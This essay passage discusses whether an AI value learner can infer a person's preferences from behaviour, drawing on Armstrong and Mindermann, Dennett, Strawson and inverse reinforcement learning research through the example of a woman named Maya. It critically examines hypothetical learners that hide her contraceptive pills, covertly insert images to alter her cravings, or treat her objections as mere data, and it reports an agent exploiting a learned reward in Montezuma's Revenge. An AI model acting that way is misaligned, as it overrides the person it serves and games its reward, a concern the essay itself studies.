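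For any pair that fits Maya, applying the planner to the reward function produces her behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. But a few more lines turn that program into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the extra lines amount to roughly "ignore the goals and run this program". All three are therefore about as short as a pair can be.

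A reasonable pair, one that matches our judgements about what Maya wants and where she goes wrong, probably has to be longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair has to include the size of every such bias in every situation. It also has to define what counts as a bias, which people dispute. For example, they disagree about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

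Suppose that, compared with Maya's behaviour alone, the indifferent planner takes 50 more bits to describe and the reasonable pair takes 1,000 more. (These numbers are invented.) If each extra bit halves a pair's starting probability, the learner will prefer the indifferent planner by 2⁹⁵⁰ to 1. More observations won't change this, because both pairs predict all of them. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

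Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable pairs are longer, and this is the weakest step in their argument. Perhaps the shortest program for Maya's behaviour works by representing her goals and her way of pursuing them, because that is roughly what her brain does. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as any, and the indifferent planner would be slightly longer, since it would have to contain a copy of the reasonable pair. Nobody has shown that this is false. But it would be surprising if the shortest program divided neatly into what we would call her goals and what we would call her mistakes.

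Even if it did, simplicity couldn't rule out the reasonable pair's mirror image, which reverses both the planner and the reward. "Choose the action with the lowest score" is no longer than "choose the action with the highest score", so it takes about as many bits to describe a Maya who seeks misery and nearly always fails as a Maya who seeks comfort fairly well. A learner that picked the mirror image would work to make her miserable. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

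Measures of agency such as Kosoy's avoid the mirror-image explanation, that a person has the opposite goals and consistently fails at them, by giving a goal credit only if the system achieves it better than chance. This assumes that people are fairly competent. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions". Nobody can derive these from observation alone. Since people often agree about what somebody else wants, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of them.

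Looking inside the agent might help, and they give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. If we could read the program she was running, we would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were good or bad. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" does represent her chance of winning, and the states of a human brain have no labels.

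### The preference stance

If behaviour and simplicity can't determine what Maya wants, saying what she wants is partly a matter of interpretation. Stuart Armstrong draws this conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Taking the preference stance toward something means treating it as having preferences that it may pursue irrationally. Dennett's intentional stance is similar, and Armstrong thinks that in practice it leaves plenty of room for mistakes. The two stances differ mainly in purpose. We take the intentional stance to predict people, and the preference stance to find out what they want so that we can help them get it.

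A reading of a person's behaviour can predict her perfectly without being a good guide to helping her, as is true of all four readings of Maya's pill. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that can predict and manipulate people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational. Armstrong writes that "it would not be wrong", because no observation contradicts this conclusion.

This conflicts with everyday experience, in which we predict people better once we understand what they want. Armstrong attributes this to an "empathy machine", an evolved ability to model others as beings like ourselves. Our goals, our understanding of our own rationality and our predictions of other people evolved together, so working out what someone wants also helps us predict them. People applied the same ability to the weather and explained it with gods. "Thor is angry" feels simpler than electromagnetism,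 but a program that specified Thor's anger would be far longer than one that specified electromagnetism. Similarly, "Maya doesn't want a baby just now" is simple for us but may be complicated for a machine without our kind of mind.

Veedrac, the commenter whose earlier remark prompted the post, objects that people really do have preferences. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denies this is wrong about a matter of fact. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. We can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder things, so a machine told to maximise the number might freeze us. The choice of scale is arbitrary, but some things are still hotter than others.

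Armstrong replies that an outside observer without human empathy wouldn't describe us as having any specific set of preferences. We can still define our preferences to some extent through empathy and self-reflection, and Armstrong thinks this is enough. An AI would then need something like our empathy to divide our behaviour into goals and mistakes as we do, though it could predict our behaviour without it. Veedrac then suggests that an observer that fully understood conscious experience would surely know that we like some things and dislike others.

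I think Veedrac is right that the theorem doesn't show preferences to be unreal. It concerns what someone can infer from a policy, which lists actions but not how anything feels. If Maya would hate to be pregnant now, it is wrong to interpret her as longing for it, even though that interpretation fits everything she does. But this doesn't make the learner's task much easier. We know that agony is bad because we have been in pain, just as we know which end of a thermometer is hot because we have touched hot things. A learner that has only Maya's behaviour needs another source for this knowledge, and human empathy is the obvious one.

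### Thermostats and levels of detail

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about value learning, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. His example is a thermostat with one temperature sensor, one dial and one furnace switch. We might say that it wants the house to be at the temperature on the dial. But if the vents that carry warm air upstairs are blocked, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, so it acts as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. We can revise our description to cover such cases, but each revision makes the description more mechanical. Eventually we are describing a device that sends a signal when one voltage is lower than another, and saying that it wants something adds nothing to that description.

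Steiner thinks that a description of what a person wants can predict their behaviour in one environment and fail in another. In our ancestors' environment, Steiner would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available, Steiner eats those instead, so we have to say that Steiner wants things that taste good. Someone whose brain is full of heroin acts as if they want more heroin, and to predict this we have to turn to anatomy and chemistry. Steiner sees no reason to say that any one of these descriptions gives the person's true values.

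The theorem holds the environment and the level of detail fixed, and shows that even when the learner has a complete and correct record of behaviour, too many pairs fit it perfectly. Steiner's difficulty is that no ordinary description of somebody's wants fits everywhere. Assuming that Maya always chose rationally would exclude the mirror image and the mistaken fitness seeker, but we still wouldn't know whether to describe her as wanting nutrition, sweetness or a particular pattern of activity in her brain. On this view, the fitness reading is a rather idealised description that works well for hunter-gatherers and badly for people with access to a pharmacy.

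But unlike a thermostat, Maya can find out that the vents are blocked. She can also learn that taking heroin would make her want more of it, and refuse the first dose. Her opinion about which version of herself to trust is evidence that no thermostat could provide. This evidence is incomplete because her opinions are vague, change with her circumstances, and don't rank every possible outcome. But it gives a learner a reason to prefer some levels of description to others.

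*The AI is the model*, a follow-up by Steiner, adds that a want makes sense only within a simplified picture of the person's whole world. An AI looking at atoms needs concepts of both Steiner and a gym to see that Steiner wants to go to the gym. Similarly, a learner would need to understand patients, wages and exams roughly as Maya does to detect her wish to become a nurse. Steiner therefore doubts that anyone could extract a person's values as a separate object, such as a table of numbers, and hand it to a machine that understood nothing else about people.

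### What more assumptions can recover

Later research has mostly asked how much a learner can recover if it does make assumptions about the planner. The usual assumption is that the agent plans well apart from random slips. Even then, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour in a single environment leaves a family of reward functions open. If r fits, then so does

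r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for any function Φ that gives each situation a number. Here E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the situations that may come next. One can think of Φ as a bonus that the agent receives on entering a situation and pays back on leaving it. Over time the payments cancel, so they never affect a choice. A learner couldn't tell, for example, whether Maya gets a bonus for being enrolled on a course that she has to give back at the end. Seeing her in environments where actions have different consequences can help, because payments that cancel in one environment may not cancel in another.

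Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to groups. Suppose Maya cooks curry whenever her sister visits. She may love curry, or she may love pleasing her sister. In their model, when two people interact, each acts on

R = r(own) + λ·r(other),

where λ is 0 for someone who ignores the other person, 1 for someone who cares equally about both, and negative for someone who wants the other to do badly. If a learner sees Maya only with her sister, many combinations of tastes and λ will fit. If it also sees her cook for a friend who hates curry, it can reject most of them. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each person appears in two groups that behave differently enough, the learner can recover every λ exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant.

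They tested a practical version in a simulated kitchen with three slightly hostile chefs, two of whom worked at a time. The method's error in estimating λ was 0.8 per cent of the error expected from random guessing when it had data from all three pairings, and 7.6 per cent when it had data from only one. In the same test, with an existing method that didn't separate the two motives, setting the AI partners to be more altruistic didn't make them more helpful, and sometimes made them less helpful.

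This resolves the ambiguity between self-interest and concern for others by assuming away the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The proof assumes that everyone knows what the others want and responds nearly optimally to them. The practical method drops some of these assumptions but still treats a reward function as more plausible if the observed behaviour is nearly optimal for it. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures capture human irrationality. They also assume that each person is equally altruistic toward everybody, so the model doesn't fit Maya, who does more for her nieces than for strangers.

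Without such assumptions, the theorem's conclusion still stands. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that an agent's behaviour can reveal its model of the world if we know its goal, but that behaviour alone can't reveal both. Realistic assumptions are also hard to add. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that every method needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that the real relationship is too complex for any model to capture fully.

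### Means mistaken for ends

A learner can make a serious mistake even about somebody who plans well, if it confuses what she wants for its own sake with what she wants for the sake of something else. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning invites this confusion, and suggests calculating the value of an outcome as the sum of its own reward and the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pill gives Maya mild nausea, worth −1, and that pregnancy this year would be worth −10. She thinks the pill lowers her chance of pregnancy from 85 per cent to 5 per cent. Then

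V(pill) = −1 + (0.85 − 0.05) × 10 = 7.

A learner that treated 7 as the reward for swallowing a pill might bring her more pills, but one that knew how the 7 arose would look for a contraceptive that didn't make her feel sick.

This structure also lets a learner infer values from other values. Given that Maya wants to become a nurse and is short of money, it can predict that she would welcome a bursary she has never heard of. De Font-Reaulx thinks a learner could use such inferences to predict people's attitudes to things they have never encountered, such as new technologies and unprecedented catastrophes. The method depends on people's values fitting together rationally, which is itself an assumption about the planner.

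Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small confusion of means with ends can do a lot of damage. Their example has three states, adapted here to Maya's studies. An ordinary week is worth 0, a week of revision is worth −1, and the week in which she passes an exam is worth 20. Each ordinary week has a 1 in 100 chance of being followed by a week of revision. After a week of revision, she can either pass the exam the next week or keep revising. If she takes each exam as soon as she can, she averages 19 points every 102 weeks, or about 0.19 a week.

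Suppose a learner gives revision a reward of 1 because she chooses to revise. Under these rewards, taking the exams earns 21 points every 102 weeks, or about 0.21 a week, while endless revision earns 1 a week. The learner will therefore keep her revising forever, which actually loses her 1 point a week, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough.

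Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent was trained on a reward function learned from human judgements, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The people comparing short clips of play presumably preferred those in which the agent got closer to the key, and the learning method treated being closer as good in itself. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by both what happens in it and how promising the agent's position is at the end, and to estimate the two separately.

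The opposite mistake, treating ends as means, would bring back the fitness reading. A learner trained to look for the end behind every means might wrongly decide that Maya's love of sweets is itself a means to having descendants.

The learner could check by considering how Maya would respond to new information. If she learned that she couldn't get pregnant, she would stop taking the pill, because she takes it only to avoid pregnancy. If she learned that becoming a nurse would do nothing for her genes, she would enrol anyway. A learner that assumes she responds sensibly to what she learns can conclude that she doesn't want to be a nurse for her genes' sake. But if it allows for the mistaken fitness seeker's biases, it can always count her enrolment as another mistake.

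## Are there other good reasons to choose the intentional stance?

Watching Maya for longer won't refute the claim that she is a mistaken fitness seeker, so a learner that rejects it needs a reason other than predictive accuracy. Dennett doesn't seem to offer one. In his 1971 paper he calls the decision to take the intentional stance "pragmatic" and "not intrinsically right or wrong". In his account, someone who refuses to take it toward a chess computer isn't making a mistake, but will lose more games. He says the choice of stance depends on whether one is the computer's opponent, redesigner or repairman.

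People have different roles toward Maya too. An advertiser wants to know what she will buy, so he thinks about her tastes and beliefs. The doctor who prescribes her pill thinks about what ovaries do. An anaesthetist would need to know her weight.

Dennett also describes the role of the theorist, which leads away from the intentional stance. A psychologist who explains what Maya does by her beliefs and desires takes her intelligence for granted. Dennett compares this to a loan, which the psychologist must repay by explaining how a brain could be built to behave so sensibly. He says we ultimately want to explain people's intelligence by their design, and their design by natural selection. Someone trying to explain Maya would therefore be right to move from her wishes toward evolution, but a value learner has a different job.

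### A helper's job

A value learner's job is to help Maya get what she wants, so it has to find out what that is. A friend who offers to carry boxes into her new flat has to ask where she wants them. Knowing how much the boxes weigh or how human backs work may help the friend, but neither fact determines which room the boxes go in.

One objection is that this only repeats the definition of a value learner and gives nobody a reason to build one rather than something else. A government worried about falling birth rates might build a machine to raise them. Its engineers could truthfully say that the machine's job requires knowledge of ovaries and of what discourages couples from having children, and that Maya's wishes matter only as obstacles. If a machine's job is enough to justify its stance, this machine's stance is justified too.

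The argument does show that people who set out to build a value learner and end up with a machine that confiscates contraceptives have failed by their own standard. They can recognize this without first accepting a moral principle. Similarly, a translator who gives a novel a happier ending has done the job badly, even if readers prefer the new ending.

The argument is weaker against evolution's purposes than it looks. It requires the learner to serve Maya's goals but doesn't help the learner find out what those goals are. A learner that took Maya for someone who seeks fitness but makes mistakes would believe it was serving her goals. The argument excludes only a learner that knowingly replaces her purposes with natural selection's.

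### What the builders want

A value learner has the job of learning values only because somebody wanted that done. In his thermostat post, Charlie Steiner concluded that people aren't agents in any sense that would let a computer read off their one true set of wants. A commenter replied that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, probably including for it to work out what they want and act on it. Somebody who wanted nothing would have no reason either to build an AI or to avoid building one.

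The commenter then argued, more boldly, that a good enough model of people should predict that somebody would come up with it, because people make models of people. Suppose Steiner models everyone as a somewhat complicated thermostat. This model fails to predict Steiner's post, because thermostats don't write posts. The commenter thought that a model that did predict the post would have to treat at least some people as agents, including the model's maker.

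Steiner's counterexample was a model of every particle in a human body. It would reproduce everything humans do, including making models, without referring to wants. The commenter accepted this for a machine with enough computing power, but pointed out that no human could use physics to predict that humans would invent physics. In practice, a human has to think of the inventors as trying to do something. The commenter granted that an AI might not have to. This is a large concession because the argument is about what an AI should do.

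Steiner also suggested a less demanding counterexample, a psychological model that explains wanting through several parts that sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes conflict. It might reproduce everything people say about their wants even though no part represents a want. The commenter doubted that anyone could use such a model to predict people cleverer than themselves. Someone who knows that Garry Kasparov wants to win can predict that he will beat a random opponent, without being able to work out his moves. But a capable AI may need to predict few people cleverer than itself.

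The commenter also asked whether Steiner was relying on the notion of wanting that the post had rejected. Steiner thought it would be bad to build an AI that assumed people were agents, and "bad" presumably meant that the AI wouldn't give people what they want. Steiner answered that the ordinary notion of wanting was enough. Steiner wants things in the sense that one useful way to model Steiner, and the way Steiner is using now, includes wants. The commenter eventually agreed that nobody could determine a single true want from a person's physical state, at least without much more psychology and philosophy. In a later post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner adds that several first-person stories may fit the same brain, and that all of them can be acceptable.

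So the builders do want something, although there may be more than one good account of what they want. Philosophers reached a similar position decades earlier, when they asked whether people could give up the intentional stance. *Mechanism and Responsibility* (Dennett, 1973) collects several of their arguments. Stuart Hampshire argued that nobody can learn about the world by observation without deciding to test what they think they know, so anyone with beliefs must also have intentions and see themselves as having them. J. E. Llewelyn argued that anyone who says we could do without the intentional stance is saying it to somebody, if only to themselves, and can't regard that listener as a mere mechanism.

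Dennett accepts the conclusion but warns that it doesn't guarantee people will keep treating anyone as an agent, since "we may all be turned into zombies next week". He worries more that people will gradually stop taking the intentional stance toward one another, and he sees no logical obstacle to that.

The same limit applies here. The builders have to think of themselves as wanting something, but they could consistently treat themselves as agents and everyone else, including Maya, as machinery. Their wants lead us to hers only if we add that they want to serve her, and then we are relying on the argument from the learner's job again.

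The builders' position excludes natural selection as the source of the learner's instructions, because natural selection gives no instructions. If a builder wants the learner to make people spread their genes, a learner that obeys is serving that builder's goal. Evolution's purposes can therefore guide the learner only if some person adopts them. But a builder is free to adopt them, and this argument would then give no reason to protect Maya's pills.

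### Screening off natural selection

Discussing analogies for deep learning on the podcast AXRP (2023), Quintin Pope gives a reason that concerns Maya herself. Natural selection influenced her values only indirectly, through genes that affect how a human brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Her values developed from that learning process, that reward circuitry and her experiences. Pope argues that these three things "screen off" the influence of evolution, meaning that once we know them about a person, evolution gives us no further information about her values.

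Screening off is a familiar idea in statistics. If we know both parents' genes, for example, the grandparents' genes don't help us predict the child's. The grandparents did influence the child, but only through the parents. In symbols, write V for Maya's values, L for her learning process, C for her reward circuitry, E for her environment and S for the history of selection. Pope's claim is that

P(V | L, C, E, S) = P(V | L, C, E).

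Suppose a learner wants to know whether Maya will enjoy sugar-free sweets, and biologists disagree about why selection favoured a sweet tooth. Some think sweetness mattered as a sign of energy, and others think it mattered as a sign of ripeness. Suppose also that people whose reward circuitry responds to sweetener have a 90 per cent chance of enjoying the sweets, and other people have a 10 per cent chance. The circuitry would respond in 60 per cent of people if the energy theory is right, and in 80 per cent if the ripeness theory is right. (These numbers are invented.) Maya's chance of enjoying the sweets is then

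energy theory: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58
ripeness theory: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A learner that knows nothing about Maya's circuitry should therefore care which theory is right. If it finds out that her circuitry responds to sweetener, the chance is 0.9 under both theories, so it no longer needs to know which is right. No real learner will know everything about how Maya learns and what has happened to her, so evolutionary history will remain useful evidence, but it becomes less useful as the learner finds out more about her.

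Pope wanted to predict the values of trained AI systems, not to defend the intentional stance. He argued that the way people acquire values during their lives is a better guide to AI training than the way evolution shaped people. He also made a point that counts against the mistaken fitness seeker. Selection can favour only differences that exist. None of our distant ancestors had the concept of inclusive fitness, so they couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection couldn't make them value it more. They could think about fruit and particular people, and could come to value those.

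This gives a learner a reason to doubt that Maya has ever had fitness as a goal, and the reason doesn't depend on how she behaves. It is a weaker reason to doubt that she has goals resembling fitness, because our ancestors presumably had some idea of children and descendants, and selection could have acted on how much they cared about them. Maya could also read about inclusive fitness and adopt it as a goal, but then she would have acquired the goal from a book.

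One objection comes from theories such as Millikan's, which hold that what a desire is for depends on its history. A copy of Maya with no ancestors, like the creature from the swamp, would save up for the nursing course just as she does, but on a strict version of such a theory it wouldn't really want anything. History would then be part of what makes something a desire to become a nurse, and information about Maya's present brain and her own lifetime couldn't replace it. But even then, Maya's goal would be to become a nurse, not to increase her fitness, because Millikan's theory allows a wish to have its own fulfilment as its function.

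It is also unclear why a nearer cause should have more authority. The executor of a will affects who gets the house more directly than the dead woman does, but the executor should follow her wishes. A defender of the fitness reading could say that Maya is the executor of her genes' will. A good reply is that the dead woman had wishes and wrote them down, while natural selection had none, but this reply doesn't rely on nearness.

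### Why stop at Maya?

If nearer causes screen off more distant ones, it isn't obvious why a learner should stop at the person. The present state of Maya's brain screens off her schooling and her childhood. The signals travelling down her arm screen off her plans, as far as the movement of her hand is concerned. A learner that always preferred the nearest cause would end up serving her muscles. (Kosoy's search for a nearby user avoids this by also requiring the user to have roughly human ability.)

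Part of the answer is that Maya's neurons are part of her, whereas natural selection happened long before she was born. Her wish to become a nurse presumably depends on what her neurons are doing while she has it. A learner that describes the neurons and a learner that describes the wish may be describing the same stretch of the causal chain, so nearness is no reason to prefer either description.

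*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a better reason to prefer the wish, one similar to Dennett's point about the stockbroker's order. An animal looks for food in many different ways, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these activities and no others. In each of them, the animal wants food. Similarly, Maya could apply for her course by post, online or in person.

This matters more when the learner has to help Maya than when it only observes her. If the website breaks down on the day of the deadline, a learner that has identified what Maya wants can suggest that she walk to the office. A learner that had recorded only the nerve signals involved in typing would have no basis for suggesting the walk instead.

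A learner can believe that a person's wish is a brain state and still describe it as a wish, because it can use that description to work out what else would satisfy the person. It doesn't have to accept Dennett's early view, which Hornsby defends, that identifying a wish with a brain state makes no sense.

Screening off is therefore a good reason to stop looking to natural selection once the learner knows enough about Maya. But it doesn't fully justify the intentional stance, because we had to appeal to what the stance brings together and lets us predict to explain why the learner should stop at the person.

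### Managing people and reasoning with them

None of these arguments explains what would be wrong with treating Maya as a mechanism if it worked. The philosopher Peter Strawson offers an answer in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). His argument rests on how much we care about other people's attitudes toward us. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you would resent it only in the second case.

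Strawson distinguishes two kinds of excuse. If we learn that someone was pushed, we stop resenting what he did but still expect consideration from him. If we learn that he is deranged or a small child, we suspend that expectation too. We move from what Strawson calls the participant attitude to the objective attitude, and begin to see him as somebody "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The objective attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but not gratitude, resentment or forgiveness. We can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but Strawson says that "you cannot reason with him".

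Suppose Maya tells a value learner that she doesn't want a baby. A learner with the objective attitude would record this as a fact about her, possibly a symptom of her bias about contraceptives, and keep planning how to get her off the pill. A learner with something like the participant attitude would treat her statement as an objection it had to answer or accept.

We can also take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults. Strawson says we do this for relief from the strains of involvement, to make policy, or out of curiosity. But he thinks human beings can't keep it up for long. He sees no need to justify the participant attitude as a whole, because it is part of the framework of human life and we couldn't give it up if we tried. He adds that if we did have a choice, we could make it rationally only by weighing what human life would gain and lose.

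A machine may be able to keep up the objective attitude forever. The people who build it decide what it will do with Maya's objections, so they have something close to the choice that Strawson thought nobody had, and they can't rely on human nature to settle it. It is hard to see what human life would gain from a powerful system that never treated anything people said as a reason.

Dennett thinks Strawson brings in morality too soon. A hunter may take the intentional stance toward a tiger, working out where it will go by imagining what he would do if he were being hunted, and then shoot it. We may not like this, but the hunter hasn't contradicted himself. And nobody wrongs a chess computer by taking it apart. Dennett therefore adds a personal stance, which seems at first sight to be the intentional stance plus a moral commitment. He calls the intentional stance "a precondition of any moral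 stance", but it isn't a moral stance by itself.

He also notes that people can be devoted to things without taking the intentional stance toward them, as a gardener is to flowers or a miser to coins. He suggests in passing that utilitarianism's central fault may be that it confuses the gardener's kind of concern with concern for persons. A learner with a gardener's concern might keep Maya well fed, rested and fertile for decades without asking her anything.

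If Dennett is right, respect is a reason to take the intentional stance only because the personal stance requires it. The intentional stance alone offers Maya little protection, because con artists also take it toward their victims, often skillfully.

### What a person can do that a pine can't

In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett asks what something needs to be a person, besides being an intentional system. Very little is needed to be an intentional system, and even pines can qualify. Loggers in Maine told him that "pines don't like to get their feet wet", and he thinks this is an efficient way to predict how pines behave. He lists six conditions of personhood: a person is rational, has states such as beliefs and desires, is the object of a certain stance, can take that stance toward others, can communicate in words, and is conscious in a special way that includes examining her own reasons.

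The last two conditions matter for responsibility. Dennett follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought we can hold people responsible for an action only if they were aware of doing it. They have to be aware of it to tell us why they did it, and only people who can take part in giving reasons can be argued into or out of anything. Maya can explain why she takes the pill. She can listen to an argument against it and change her mind, or give an answer that ought to change the learner's mind.

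In the 1973 paper Dennett warned that it was becoming easier to bypass this ability. For most of history, people who wanted to control others had to appeal to their reason, even if they did so with threats, lies or bribes. Drugs, hypnosis and brainwashing gave them a real choice of stance. Dennett was most puzzled by cases where someone is treated as less than a person for her own good. He asked, for example, what we should think if mass hypnosis could make people stop wanting to smoke.

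A capable learner might discover that a sequence of flashing images would end Maya's craving for sweets. If she asked for the images, as people ask a hypnotist to help them stop smoking, the learner could show them without disrespect. But even if her teeth improved, the learner would be managing her if it secretly inserted the images into her evening television.

Basing this argument on Dennett's account of persons raises a difficulty, because he says that treating something as a person is partly what makes it one. If so, the learner can't simply observe that Maya is a person and conclude that it must treat her as one. But her friends and colleagues have treated her as a person for years, and she could give reasons before anyone built the learner, so whether she is a person doesn't depend on the learner's attitude. A harder problem is that somebody who thinks persons deserve no special treatment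 won't change their mind on learning that Maya is one. The argument from respect is about what treating people well involves, and it assumes that we should.

Respect gives a strong argument against acting on evolution's purposes against Maya's will, though it doesn't refute the fitness reading. Natural selection can't give a reason or respond to one, so it has no standing in a disagreement about the pill. A respectful learner might still suspect that Maya wants descendants more than she realises. It could tell her so and explain why, but it couldn't hide the pills after she had considered the suggestion and said no.

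### Rejecting a goal

Unlike natural selection, Maya can also be better or worse off. An unwanted pregnancy could harm her greatly, whereas selection isn't harmed if she has no children. This is a good reason not to weigh her wishes against evolution's purposes. It doesn't count against reading Maya as a mistaken fitness seeker, because on that reading she herself loses by having no descendants.

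A better reply to that reading is that Maya can be told about it and disown it. Dennett discusses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that persons have desires about their own desires. Someone might be curious what it feels like to desire heroin, without wanting that desire to move them to take any. A person may also want a particular desire to guide what she does. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and thinks that only something able to form one can be a person. He calls creatures that have desires but no second-order volitions "wantons".

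Suppose the learner tells Maya that, deep down, she may want as many descendants as possible. She might admit that she feels something like that when she holds her sister's baby, but still not want to live by that feeling. The learner may have found a real desire that she doesn't want to act on.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Maya's rejection of the reading can't prove that it is false. But if the learner acted on the reading after she rejected it, it would be siding with a hypothetical part of Maya against the person who is speaking to it. Whether it may do that is a moral question, which it can't settle by collecting more data about her behaviour.

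A more practical worry is that people can be made to endorse things. Dennett tells three stories about a man named Tom. Somebody has implanted in him the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In the first story, someone asks for the brother's name. Tom can't think of one, remembers he was an only child, and drops the belief. In another, Tom agrees that he was an only child but still insists he has a brother, so the operation has damaged his reason. Dennett concludes that nobody can simply insert a belief, because a belief is something a person endorses as fitting with her other beliefs. He thinks much the same is true of desires and intentions.

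If somebody implanted a desire for ten children in Maya, she would presumably think about her age, her savings and her course. The desire would either give way to these considerations or resist them all and be an obsession. Dennett's remaining story is more troubling, because the operation has replaced many of Tom's memories. He names his brother, Sam, describes their childhood together, and may take a long time to notice anything wrong. A sufficiently thorough manipulator could probably get Maya to endorse having ten children too, so her endorsement is good evidence only if the learner hasn't engineered it.

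### Large families and small children

Some people do want many descendants. Suppose Maya's cousin Daniel wants ten children. A learner should help him if it can, for the same reason that it should help Maya get her pills. It should also find out why he wants them. If he would be just as happy to adopt, he wants a large family rather than copies of his genes. If he wants to be the ancestor of a great many people, he may prefer to donate to a sperm bank.

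A few people might go further, read about inclusive fitness and decide to live by it. A learner using the intentional stance would then correctly attribute evolution's purpose to them. It would still have to consider the interests of any partner and children, as it would with any other ambition. Daniel's decision to live by inclusive fitness would also be no evidence about Maya's values. Requiring endorsement therefore doesn't exclude evolution's purposes in every case, which seems right.

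Infants are a harder case. They can't give reasons or reject a goal others attribute to them, and Frankfurt counts small children as wantons. Dennett observes that we deny infants at least some important elements of personhood. He also thinks any threshold for personhood would be arbitrary, since nobody fully meets his conditions. A learner that considered only the interests of persons would need such a threshold, and babies would probably fall below it.

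Infants do have interests, because they can be hungry, frightened or in pain. To look after a baby, a learner would have to rely heavily on the design stance, since much of what it knew about the baby's needs would come from knowing how babies' bodies work. It can use this knowledge without adopting evolution's purposes. Suppose a baby has a cancer that doctors can cure only with a treatment that will leave her sterile. The cure would do little for her inclusive fitness, apart from whatever help she might one day give her relatives, but her parents would be unlikely to think it achieved little. The learner can use what it knows about her body to save her life, and her interest in living doesn't depend on whether she can have children.

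The baby will also grow up and have opinions. Her parents can try to make choices for her that she can later accept or reject, although her upbringing will influence which she accepts. An adult who can no longer speak is an easier case. If Maya were unconscious after an accident, the learner could go by what she had said and done before. For a baby, something like the gardener's concern may be the best anyone can manage at first, but Maya can answer the learner's questions, so it would have no such excuse with her.

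### Which reasons assume that people matter?

Someone who cared nothing about people could accept two of these arguments. One rests on the fact that the builders want something, and the other on the causal fact that Maya's brain and upbringing screen off natural selection. Neither fact depends on the other. The argument from the learner's job is less independent, because the job exists only if the builders want it done.

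The arguments from respect, endorsement and interests all assume that people matter. The first two overlap, since both rely on Maya's ability to consider reasons, and neither applies when the learner meets a baby. The argument from interests doesn't need that ability, but it does assume that harming somebody is bad. Without an assumption like this, a builder could agree that Maya is an agent, that she wants to become a nurse and that natural selection wants nothing, and still see no reason to help her.
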